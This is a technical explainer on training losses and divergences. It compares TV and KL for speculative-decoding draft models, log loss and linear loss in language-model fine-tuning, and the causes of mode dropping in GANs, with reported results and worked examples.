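When Shao and colleagues trained models from random weights, log loss converged fastest and gave the best results. The alternatives did better when used to fine-tune a model already trained on log loss. Fine-tuning on the Brier score raised BLEU from 27.61 to 28.01 on English-to-German translation. When they taught the language model LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, replacing log loss with the Brier score raised its average BLEU on four translation tasks from 17.6 to 20.9.

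The second stage improved BLEU but made the models' logarithmic score much worse. A strictly proper score is minimised only at q = p, but it may penalise a dropped mode only lightly. If p has two modes and the model drops the one with weight ε, the excess Brier loss is only 2ε², or 0.02 for the diagram method. A model too simple to match p can therefore drop modes under the Brier score too.

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies squared scoring to models that generate text through continuous vectors.

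### Speculative decoding

The main obstacle disappears when the target distribution comes from another model. In speculative decoding, p is the large model's distribution and q is the small draft model's. A program can calculate both for every token, so it can calculate TV and its gradient exactly.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes speculative decoding, a method in which a draft model affects the speed of the output but not its distribution. The draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes about as long as producing one token. The program accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the large model's probability for x and q(x) is the draft model's. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining proposals and draws a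 replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Under this rule, x is both proposed and accepted with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and the overall acceptance rate is 1 − TV, so a rejection has probability TV. The shortfalls max(0, p(x) − q(x)) also add up to TV, so the replacement is x with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x))/TV. Adding the two ways of producing x gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + TV × max(0, p(x) − q(x))/TV = p(x)

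The output has exactly the large model's distribution, however poor the draft model is.

Suppose a sentence begins "The meeting is on" and the large model assigns probability to three possible next tokens. Draft model A almost never proposes the least likely one, while draft model B proposes it too often.

| Token | Large model | Draft A | Smaller of large model and A | Draft B | Smaller of large model and B |
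|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Tuesday | 0.30 | 0.349 | 0.300 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Friday | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.901 | 1 | 0.85 |

The large model accepts 90.1% of A's proposals and 85% of B's. But forward KL is 0.367 nats for A and 0.057 for B, so training on KL would favour B, the slower draft.

A gives Friday too little probability, but this doesn't affect the text that the user sees. When A proposes Monday, the large model accepts it with probability 0.60/0.65, or 92%. A gives Monday and Tuesday too much probability, so Friday replaces every rejected proposal. Rejections happen 9.9% of the time and A proposes Friday another 0.1% of the time, so Friday appears the correct 10% of the time.

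If the acceptance rate is α at every position and the draft model proposes K tokens, each run of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(K+1))/(1 − α)

tokens, including the one that the large model supplies itself. For K = 7, that is 5.7 tokens with A's acceptance rate and 4.9 with B's.

Real acceptance rates are in the same range. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) reports rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, and estimates that a rate of 0.8 doubles the throughput of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at the same cost per token. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no method that preserves the large model's distribution has fewer rejections than the standard acceptance rule, so changing the rule could not compensate for a poor draft.

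### Draft models trained on TV and on KL

TV is therefore the right measure of a draft model's errors at each token, but it can be a poor loss, especially when training starts from random weights, because its gradient is weak for tokens to which the draft model gives far too little probability.

Samarin and colleagues tested a loss that moves from KL to TV:

λ KL + (1 − λ) TV, with λ = e^(−3α)

Here α is the current acceptance rate. At α = 0 the loss is pure KL, and at α = 0.8 the weight on KL falls to 9%. Across six large models, training with this hybrid loss produced 3.5 to 8.2% more tokens per run than training on KL alone when the models sampled from their unaltered probabilities (temperature 1). The gain was at most 1.8% when the large model always chose its most likely token. Acceptance then depends only on whether the draft model picks the same token, so 1 − TV no longer gives the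 acceptance rate.

In the newest comparison, in *TVP*, Sharma (2026) trained with each loss on the same data in the same order and tuned the learning rate. The table shows the average number of tokens per run, at a temperature of 1, for draft models for large models with 8 billion parameters.

| Loss | Samarin and colleagues, random start | Sharma, random start | Sharma, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
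| KL | 3.86 | 4.33 | 4.14 |
| TV | 3.01 | 4.47 | 4.42 |
| KL-to-TV hybrid | 4.01 | 4.60 | 4.40 |
| TVP | not tested | 4.65 | 4.48 |

In fine-tuning, where the draft model already gives reasonable probabilities, plain TV beats KL by 6.6% and matches the hybrid. KL does even worse when the draft model proposes 15 tokens at a time instead of 7.

The results for random starts conflict. Pure TV was 22% worse than KL for Samarin and colleagues but 3% better for Sharma. The two experiments used different large models, draft architectures and learning rates, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Adding some KL to TV helped in both experiments. Sharma found that a fixed mixture of 90% TV and 10% KL did almost as well as the hybrid.

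TVP, Sharma's own loss, replaces the mixture with a gradual change in the penalty itself. For each token that the draft makes too rare, let r be q(x)/p(x). The penalty, averaged over the large model's tokens, is

(1 − r^β)/β

At β = 1, this average is TV. As β approaches 0, the penalty approaches −log r, and the limiting loss differs from forward KL by at most the TV. If the model gives a token a thousandth of its target probability, the penalty is 6.9 in the limit β → 0, 1.9 at β = 0.5 and 1.0 at β = 1.

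Sharma raises β steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 80% of training, so neglected tokens get their strongest push at the start. Reversing the schedule lowered the number of tokens per run by 8.3%. Keeping β at 0 throughout fine-tuning gave a result 6.7% below plain TV's, about as poor as KL's.

A draft model can also be trained directly to maximise the number of accepted tokens. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this beats KL if the loss suits the way the large model chooses its tokens. Sharma's version was 1.9% worse than TV in fine-tuning and 9.5% worse from a random start. A later token counts only if the large model accepts all the earlier ones, so the later positions get almost no training while acceptance is low. At an acceptance rate of 0.3, the fifth token counts in fewer than one run in a hundred.

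Sharma also sorted the positions in the text by the entropy of the large model's next-token distribution. These are the acceptance rates for draft models fine-tuned to serve a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Entropy (nats) | Share of positions | Trained on TV | Trained on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 47.6% | 0.877 | 0.819 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 0.569 |
| 1 to 2 | 13.0% | 0.460 | 0.479 |
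| Above 3 | 0.1% | 0.239 | 0.312 |

Training on TV works better where the large model is nearly certain of the next token. A draft model trained on KL spreads its probability more widely, which wastes proposals at these positions but helps where many tokens are plausible. TV is better overall because the nearly certain positions are so common.

The draft model trained on TV also has the higher forward KL at every level of entropy, with 0.79 nats against 0.46 where the large model's entropy is lowest. It assigns too little probability to more of the tokens the large model might write. Speculative decoding can tolerate this because the large model supplies the missing tokens after a rejection, but they would stay missing if the draft model wrote text on its own.

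## Fine-tuning language models with log loss or linear loss

Unlike a draft model, a fine-tuned language model has no second model to correct its output, so any answers it drops stay missing. In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model continues training on example responses to prompts. The usual loss is log loss, −log q, but several research groups have recently reported higher accuracy with linear loss, 1 − q.

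### A family that contains both losses

The broadest comparison comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, who trained models on the loss

(1 − q^α)/α

where q is the model's probability for the next token of the example. At α = 1 this is linear loss, and as α approaches 0 it approaches log loss. Sharma's penalty for draft models has the same form, with the ratio q/p in place of q.

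The loss falls as q rises, at a rate of q^(α−1). Raising the token's logit raises q at a rate of q(1 − q). Multiplying the two gives the pull on the correct token's logit:

q^α(1 − q)

When the model gives the target token a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 0.99 under log loss and 0.0099 under linear loss, a hundred times smaller.

The value of α also decides which model minimises the loss. If the model can set every probability freely and α is between 0 and 1, the minimum has q in proportion to p^(1/(1−α)), which exaggerates the common outcomes. For data with 90% algebra and 10% diagrams, the results are:

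| α | Pull at q = 0.01 | Pull at q = 0.5 | Diagram share at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| 1 (linear loss) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0 |

*Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's log loss by the token's probability q and treats that multiplier as a constant. This gives exactly the gradient of linear loss. The method was meant to remove a factor of 1/q, which appears when the log-loss gradient is written in the form used for reinforcement learning and grows without limit for unlikely tokens. But the softmax cancels that factor, and the same paper notes that the gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded.

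### Gains in maths, failure on puzzles

Li and colleagues' study covers 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. In the main experiments, models trained for one pass over 67,000 maths problems with worked solutions, 23,000 medical questions, or 40,000 synthetic puzzles that involve reading words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Maths scores are averaged over five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

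| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Linear loss | Log loss where q ≥ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 | 10.33 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 | 18.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 | 32.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 | 38.16 |

The last column shows results for log loss that skips every token to which the model gives a probability below 0.2. It does about as well as linear loss, so most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, and the shape of the loss for the other tokens seems to matter less. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on the 10% of tokens to which it had given the highest probability before fine-tuning, every loss they tried did better than log loss applied to all tokens.

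In medicine, the two losses gave nearly equal results. Log loss scored higher by 1.7, 1.3 and 0.1 points on three models, and linear loss by 0.3 on the fourth. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training on log loss and none after training on linear loss. Three other models solved between 0.6% and 1.3% with log loss and none with linear loss. Fine-tuning with linear loss also made Qwen2.5-7B's answers less similar to the correct ones, lowering their similarity score from 44.9 to 10.2, while log loss raised it to 82.5.

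Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the models already predicted the training text. Before fine-tuning, the models gave its tokens an average probability of 0.76 to 0.81 in maths, 0.50 to 0.59 in medicine and 0.01 to 0.07 on the puzzles. If a model gives most of a solution high probability, the few unlikely tokens may be the writer's quirks or mistakes, and ignoring them does little harm. But if the model gives nearly every token low probability, linear loss hardly trains it on the right answers.

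The puzzles are an example of this second problem. Linear loss directly maximises the average probability of the training tokens, yet log loss achieved a higher average. So linear loss failed by its own measure because its gradient was too weak, rather than because its minimum favours the most likely outcome.

Results in other domains fit the same explanation. On coding benchmarks, a model with extensive pretraining on code scored 77.8 with linear loss and 74.7 with log loss. In seven languages with little pretraining text, such as Wolof and Zulu, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 11.5 with linear loss and 16.1 with log loss. The researchers also fine-tuned models of three sizes to follow general instructions. In head-to-head comparisons with log loss, the linear-loss model won 41% at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. But the learning rate also fell fiftyfold from the smallest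 model to the largest, so size may not be the only cause.

### Mistakes in the data

Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Two models that already correctly answered more than 80% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, still did better with log loss when the training labels were right. The larger model reached 95.0% accuracy with log loss and 93.4% with linear loss. When some wrong labels were added to the training data, its accuracy fell to 27.0% with log loss, close to guessing among four options, but only to 91.6% with linear loss.

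That collapse is larger than one would expect. If only a minority of labels are wrong, the correct answer is still the most likely one at the minimum of log loss, so a model that fitted the labels well would become less confident but keep most of its accuracy. The experiment still suggests that the advantage of linear loss depends on errors in the data as well as on the model's knowledge.

Li and colleagues' theorem about strong models also depends on how many training tokens are wrong. It compares how quickly each loss begins to raise the model's probability for the right token, q, assuming each position has only one right token. If every training token is right, log loss is faster however much the model knows, because its gradient points in the same direction and is 1/q times as large. Linear loss can be faster only if enough of the training tokens are wrong.

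### Longer solutions

An unlikely token can also be the one that a model most needs to learn. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared the two losses on solutions of three lengths. The short ones averaged 426 tokens and came from the same maths collection that Li and colleagues used. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the medium ones, which averaged 1,337 tokens, and the long ones, which averaged 9,062. These are the average accuracies on five maths benchmarks:

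| Model | Short, log loss | Short, linear loss | Long, log loss | Long, linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 | 37.4 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 43.0 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 21.8 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

Li and colleagues' maths result holds for the short solutions but reverses for the long ones. On the medium solutions, linear loss led by only 0.4 to 1.3 points.

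Long solutions contain many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the writer checks a step or tries another approach. Yu and colleagues argue that the student model gives such shifts low probability, so it only partly learns them with linear loss. The lengths of the students' answers are consistent with this. After training on long solutions with linear loss, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer, twice as many as with log loss, as if it had not learned when to stop. Qwen3-4B wrote about 6,000 tokens, half as many as with log loss.

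The three sets of solutions also differ in who wrote them, and the models made one pass over the short set but three over the others. Both losses were run with the same settings, though tuning them separately might have helped linear loss, which has weaker gradients. The data still mattered more than the loss, since every model did better with log loss on medium solutions than with linear loss on short ones (39.2 against 33.9 for Qwen2.5-7B). On the short solutions, log loss left that model scoring slightly lower than before fine-tuning, so linear loss may have helped mainly by limiting the harm from poor examples.

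### Accuracy and coverage

These scores all measure the chance that a single sampled answer is right. A model can raise that chance by concentrating on its most common method, even if it never solves the problems that need a different one. The coverage profile, which is the share of the data to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, would detect this, but Li and colleagues didn't measure it or count how many problems the model solved over repeated attempts.

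Yu and colleagues counted them for models trained on the medium solutions. The last three columns give the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Accuracy before | Log loss | Linear loss | Solved in 16 before | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 30.7 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 62.8 | 69.6 | 62.5 |
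| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 56.3 | 68.1 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 49.3 | 60.7 | 61.7 |

Linear loss gives slightly higher accuracy than log loss on all four models, but two of them solve about seven percentage points fewer problems in 16 attempts when trained with it. Training Qwen3-4B with linear loss more than doubled its accuracy without increasing the number of problems it solved in 16 attempts. Linear loss also did worse on the same two models when the researchers trained only on solutions with wrong final answers, so the gap probably isn't an accident of one training run. On the other two models, linear loss did about as well as log loss or better. A loss that favours the most likely outcome can therefore reduce coverage in practice, though it doesn't always do so.

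### Does log loss narrow a model's output?

Log loss also has a reputation for reducing diversity. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six general-purpose models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example responses. They then sampled several answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts and measured how much the wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model also scored the quality of the answers out of 5. The results for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on short instructions are typical.

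| Training | Overlap | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Log loss | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With log loss, overlap rose for all six models on these prompts and for five of the six on story writing. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the change to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting some of the variety it learned in pretraining.

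The other losses in the table have the opposite effect to linear loss. Focal loss, −(1 − q)^γ log q, reduces the weight of tokens to which the model already gives high probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as log loss applied to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, in which each one is raised to the power 1/β, with β below 1, and rescaled to sum to 1. At the minimum, the sharpened copy matches the data, so the model itself is flatter than the data, with q proportional to p^β. At β = 0.7, a diagram method with a 10% share of the data would get 17.7%. TOFU, their own loss, combines the ideas behind focal loss and GEM.

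More variety doesn't necessarily mean a better fit. The α family makes common outcomes too common, GEM makes rare ones too common, and only log loss has its minimum at q = p. The λ-PR loss stops training on a token once the model gives it enough probability. Its answers overlapped least, but they were much worse than those of the untrained Mistral model.

Extra variety did help with repeated attempts at maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, replacing log loss with TOFU raised coverage, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once, from 81.7% to 88.0%. But the average success rate of a single answer fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. On a harder set, coverage rose from 30.9% to 38.6% and the success rate barely changed. Linear loss had the reverse effect on two of Yu and colleagues' models.

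### Comparing with the people a model should imitate

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that standard fine-tuning inherently reduces diversity, but they compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before training. If the responses in Alpaca are more uniform than the web text used in pretraining, a model that fits them perfectly will also become more uniform. A loss of diversity relative to the original model therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned model has dropped part of Alpaca.

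Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the target population as the reference instead. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, and divide the model's value by the population's. This is the collision ratio:

Σ q(x)² / Σ p(x)²

A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much. For a population that uses algebra 90% of the time and diagrams 10% of the time:

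| Model (algebra, diagram) | Collision probability | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.22 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.82 | 1 |

The last row shows that a model can reverse the two shares and still get a perfect ratio. The ratio also barely changes when a model drops a small mode, since losing one with a 1% share raises it only to 1.02.

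Skobelev and colleagues prove that a low forward KL keeps the two collision probabilities close:

|Σ q(x)² − Σ p(x)²| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The probability that two independently drawn answers match differs between p and q by at most the TV between pairs drawn from p and pairs drawn from q, because a match is an event on pairs. KL adds up over independent draws, so the KL between pairs is 2KL(p‖q), and Pinsker's inequality limits their TV to √KL(p‖q). The difference in match probability is also at most twice the TV between p and q, so a small TV limits it too.

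With little data, a model's output can be too varied or too repetitive, but random error increases repetition on average. Suppose the correct share of diagrams is 10%, and half of all training runs give them 5% while the other half give them 15%. The average share is correct, but the average collision probability is 0.825 instead of 0.82. A consistent bias can outweigh this effect, for instance if the model starts with its probability spread too evenly. In the researchers' experiments, small models trained from random weights on an artificial language produced output that was too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most others.

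In the main experiment, four language models learned to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups would. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a median close to 1. After about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The median TV between the model's answers and people's also fell, from a range of 0.32–0.76 to a range of 0.06–0.11, so the ratios didn't improve through the kind of coincidence shown in the table's last row.

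A second experiment used human-written solutions to coding problems and measured how similar their structure was. Two models were initially too varied and two too repetitive, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning with plain log loss moved all four ratios closer to 1. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because its bound is useful only when a program's total KL is below 1 nat, and programs can be hundreds of tokens long.

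The conflict with Klypa and Cherednichenko is therefore partly about what to measure, since log loss can make a model less varied than it was and still bring it closer to the data. Both studies found that small datasets are risky. The survey model that began near 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered, so someone who stopped training after a few examples would have seen log loss cause a collapse. Skobelev and colleagues limit their conclusion to supervised fine-tuning, since training on rewards can aim at a narrower target however much data there is.

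### Several responses to each prompt

Fine-tuning datasets usually contain a single response to each prompt. Log loss and linear loss are then both lowest when the model gives that response all the probability, although *SED-SFT* (2026) attributes the model's shift towards it to log loss. Other responses keep some probability only if the model learns them from similar prompts.

*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies the obvious remedy of keeping several responses per prompt. If 10% of the valid solutions to a problem use a diagram, the chance that no randomly chosen example uses one is 90% with one example and 19% with sixteen.

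Extra responses have diminishing returns. With N prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the average loss is

A/N + B/(NK)

where A measures how much the loss varies between prompts and B how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. More responses shrink only the second term. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a new response, the best K for a fixed budget is √(cB/A). For one dataset of instructions, B/A was 0.75, so at c = 10 the best number is between two and three.

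The ratio B/A correctly indicated where extra responses would help most. Going from one response per prompt to two lowered the log loss on unseen responses from 0.792 to 0.712 for programming problems, where B/A was 1.10, but only from 0.909 to 0.893 for dialogue, where B/A was 0.12. On the instruction dataset, tests with seven models found that the loss kept falling up to 16 responses per prompt, while a measure of how well the models' answers covered the reference answers levelled off after about 8.

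Some of this improvement comes from having more text to train on. In a smaller experiment, training on one response per prompt gave a loss of 1.691, and training on four different responses lowered it to 1.622. Four paraphrases of the prompt, each with a different response, gave a similar loss of 1.616. But four paraphrases with nearly identical responses still reached 1.630, so most of the gain didn't depend on training on new kinds of answer.

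Like Skobelev and colleagues, Amin and colleagues find that plain log loss moves a model towards the distribution of responses it trains on, so the selection of responses matters as much as the loss. Many teams generate a pool of candidates and keep those with the highest scores from a reward model. In Amin and colleagues' comparison, this produced the highest rewards but the least diverse answers and the worst log loss on unseen responses, while choosing at random from the pool gave the best log loss. If the reward model scores algebra slightly higher than diagrams, a larger pool makes the top-scoring response more likely to use algebra, until the training set contains no diagrams. A model that never produces a diagram could then reach a forward KL of zero on that training set.

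## Adversarial training and missing modes

Training on log loss or linear loss requires q(x), the model's probability for a given outcome. Many image generators use a neural network to turn random numbers into an image, which makes it easy to draw samples from q but impractical to calculate the probability of a given photograph. Adversarial training avoids this by estimating the ratio p/q from samples. Models trained this way often produce sharp images but drop modes, and researchers disagree about whether the divergence is the cause.

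### A generator and a discriminator

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) proposed training two networks against each other. The generator produces samples. The discriminator receives one sample x at a time, half of them real and half generated, and estimates the probability D(x) that x is real. Training alternates between improving these estimates and changing the generator so that its samples receive a higher D(x).

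The best possible estimate is the share of real samples among all samples of x:

D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

For the ideal discriminator, dividing D by 1 − D gives p/q. Suppose 10% of the solutions in the data use a diagram and 90% use algebra, but the generator uses a diagram 1% of the time and algebra otherwise. The ideal discriminator assigns a diagram solution 0.1/0.11, or 0.91, and an algebra solution 0.9/1.89, or 0.48. These correspond to p/q ratios of 10 and 0.91.

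In the original version, training adjusts the generator to lower the average of log(1 − D) over its own samples. If the discriminator D is ideal, this minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2.

### A game for any f-divergence

Nowozin and colleagues extended the method, under the name f-GAN, to every f-divergence. The extension rests on the fact that a convex curve never falls below its tangent lines. For a line of slope s, let f*(s) be the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. Then for every t,

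f(t) ≥ st − f*(s)

Now set t to p(x)/q(x), choose a slope T(x) for each outcome, and average both sides under q. The left side becomes the divergence, and since q × (p/q) = p, the first term on the right becomes an average under p:

D_f(p‖q) ≥ (average of T under p) − (average of f*(T) under q)

The two sides are equal when T(x) is the slope of f at p(x)/q(x). Both averages can be estimated from samples alone, so a discriminator network can compute T and be trained to raise the right side, while the generator is trained to lower it.

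For forward KL, f*(s) is e^(s−1) and the best T is 1 + log(p/q), which has no upper limit. If the generator drops a mode completely, the discriminator can keep raising T there, because no generated samples fall in that region to add to the second term. The KL estimate then grows until the network itself limits it.

For TV, the slopes of ½|t − 1| are −½ and ½, so the discriminator's output only has to cover the range between them. Within that range f*(s) = s, and the bound becomes

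TV(p, q) = the largest value, over all T between −½ and ½, of (average of T under p) − (average of T under q)

In the valley, the best T is ½ on warm days and −½ on all others. Warm days have probability 40% under p and 20% under q, so T averages −0.1 under p and −0.3 under q. The difference between these averages is the TV of 0.2.

Nowozin and colleagues keep the output between −½ and ½ by passing it through the function ½ tanh. But they didn't include TV among the eight objectives they compared on images of handwritten digits, and it may train poorly because the generator's gradient depends on how T changes when a sample changes slightly. The best T for TV is flat except where p and q cross, so fewer samples provide a useful gradient as the discriminator improves.

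### When the distributions don't overlap

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example in which TV doesn't show which way to adjust the generator. The data lie on a vertical line one unit long, and the generator puts its samples on a parallel line at distance θ. Unless θ is zero, the lines share no points, so TV is 1 and KL is infinite in both directions. Moving the generator's line closer to the data therefore improves neither score until the lines coincide.

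The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn q into p. In this example it equals θ, so it falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

Another remedy is to add random noise to both lines so that they overlap. The table shows the effect of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| θ | TV | Earth mover's distance | TV with noise | Forward KL with noise (nats) |
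|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9999994 | 50 |

Noise makes KL finite and gives it a strong slope at every distance. At θ = 1, KL falls by 100 nats per unit of distance as the lines approach each other, while TV falls by only 0.000015. TV becomes useful only once the lines are within a few standard deviations of each other. But noise also makes images blurry.

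Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argue in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that real image generators face much the same problem. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can produce only images on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and photographs seem to lie on thin surfaces too. Two such surfaces generally meet only in a set of zero probability, just as two curves on a sheet of paper cross at isolated points. TV is then 1 and both KL divergences are infinite, however good the generated images look.

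To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for up to 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. This discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. As it improved, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank rapidly, which made the generator harder to train.

The earth mover's distance also has a corresponding game, in which the discriminator maximises the average of T under p minus its average under q. The formula is the same as for TV, but the limit is on how steeply T can change instead of how large it can get. T can therefore keep rising all the way from the generated samples to the real ones. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this limit crudely, by keeping every weight in the discriminator between −0.01 and 0.01.

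The earth mover's distance solves the problem of direction, but it does not penalise dropped modes as KL does. The penalty for dropping a mode is roughly the mode's weight times its distance from the rest of the data. For the 90/10 mixture of bell curves at 0 and 10, a model that leaves out the small cluster is at a distance of exactly 1. The penalty is always finite, and it is close to zero for a small mode near the others.

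### The case for blaming the divergence

The popular explanation for missing modes is that GANs minimise a divergence that barely penalises them. The original generator loss, log(1 − D), has little slope when D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real, is close to 0. If D is 0.01, raising the discriminator's logit lowers the loss at a rate of only 0.01. Most engineers therefore train the generator on −log D, which falls at a rate of 0.99 at the same point.

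This swap also changes the divergence. Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, worked out which divergence the new loss corresponds to and found that it resembles reverse KL. When they fitted one bell curve to two clusters, it favoured the higher cluster even more than reverse KL did. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, later corrected the formula, because Poole and colleagues had matched the value of the loss instead of its gradient. With an ideal discriminator, the gradient is that of

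2 KL(½p + ½q‖p)

which Shannon and colleagues call the softened reverse KL. It equals reverse KL minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a form that Arjovsky and Bottou had already derived.

| Error | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Softened reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q drops a mode of weight 10% and scales up the rest | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| q puts 10% where p is zero | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 | infinite |

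The original GAN loss penalises dropping a mode and placing probability where there is no data equally. The loss more commonly used penalises misplaced probability without limit but barely penalises a dropped mode. This is consistent with the reputation of GANs for producing sharp images with little variety.

Poole and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by training image generators on the CIFAR-10 photographs with the same networks and settings but different divergences for the generator. With the most mode-seeking divergences, greens and browns dominated the images and some kinds of object were underrepresented. With forward KL, the colours and objects were more varied, and the images looked no worse. This is good evidence that the divergence has some effect, but the researchers judged variety by eye and didn't count modes.

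Results from Nowozin and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. On handwritten digits, the estimated log-likelihood of unseen images was 416 nats for forward KL, 367 for Jensen-Shannon and 319 for reverse KL. But repeated runs differed by up to 50 nats, and the researchers warned that the estimates were unreliable for images of this size.

### The case against

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) rejects the popular explanation that GANs produce sharp images and miss modes because their objective resembles reverse KL, a view Goodfellow had once accepted. First, f-GANs trained on forward KL also produced sharp images and tended to cover only a few modes. Second, GANs often cover fewer modes than their networks could represent. Reverse KL does not explain this, since it is zero only when q = p, and a model that can represent another mode can lower the divergence by covering it.

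Shannon and colleagues' analysis weakens the first reason. For forward KL, the best T is 1 + log(p/q), and the generator should lower the bound given above. Nowozin and colleagues recommend raising the average of T over generated samples instead, and report that this swap is useful for divergences other than the original one. But the average of T under q is

1 + (average of log(p/q) under q) = 1 − KL(q‖p)

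so raising it minimises reverse KL. If the forward KL generators in the tutorial used the swap, they were really trained on the opposite direction, and their missing modes would be no surprise.

Even without the swap, a GAN can't make full use of forward KL's strong penalty. Suppose the generator draws a diagram in one of every thousand solutions instead of one in ten. In maximum likelihood training, a batch of 64 real solutions almost always includes a diagram, and each one raises the model's probability for diagrams. In a GAN, the generator's gradient comes from its own samples, and 94% of batches of 64 contain no diagram. In the other 6%, the forward KL gradient gives each diagram a weight of p/q, or 100. The gradient is correct on average, but it relies on rare, very large corrections, which stop if the generator no longer draws any diagrams. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) makes a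 similar point about video generators trained on reverse KL, where training cannot recover a mode that the student no longer produces.

Goodfellow explains missing modes by the order in which the two players move. The theory assumes that the discriminator responds fully to every change in the generator. If the generator instead trains for long against a fixed discriminator, its best response is to produce only the sample with the highest discriminator score. In the algebra-and-diagram example, diagrams score 0.91 and algebra 0.48, so the generator's best response is to produce only diagrams. The discriminator then learns to reject diagrams, and the generator switches to algebra. The tutorial shows a GAN cycling in this way between clusters of points in a plane, producing only one cluster at a time.

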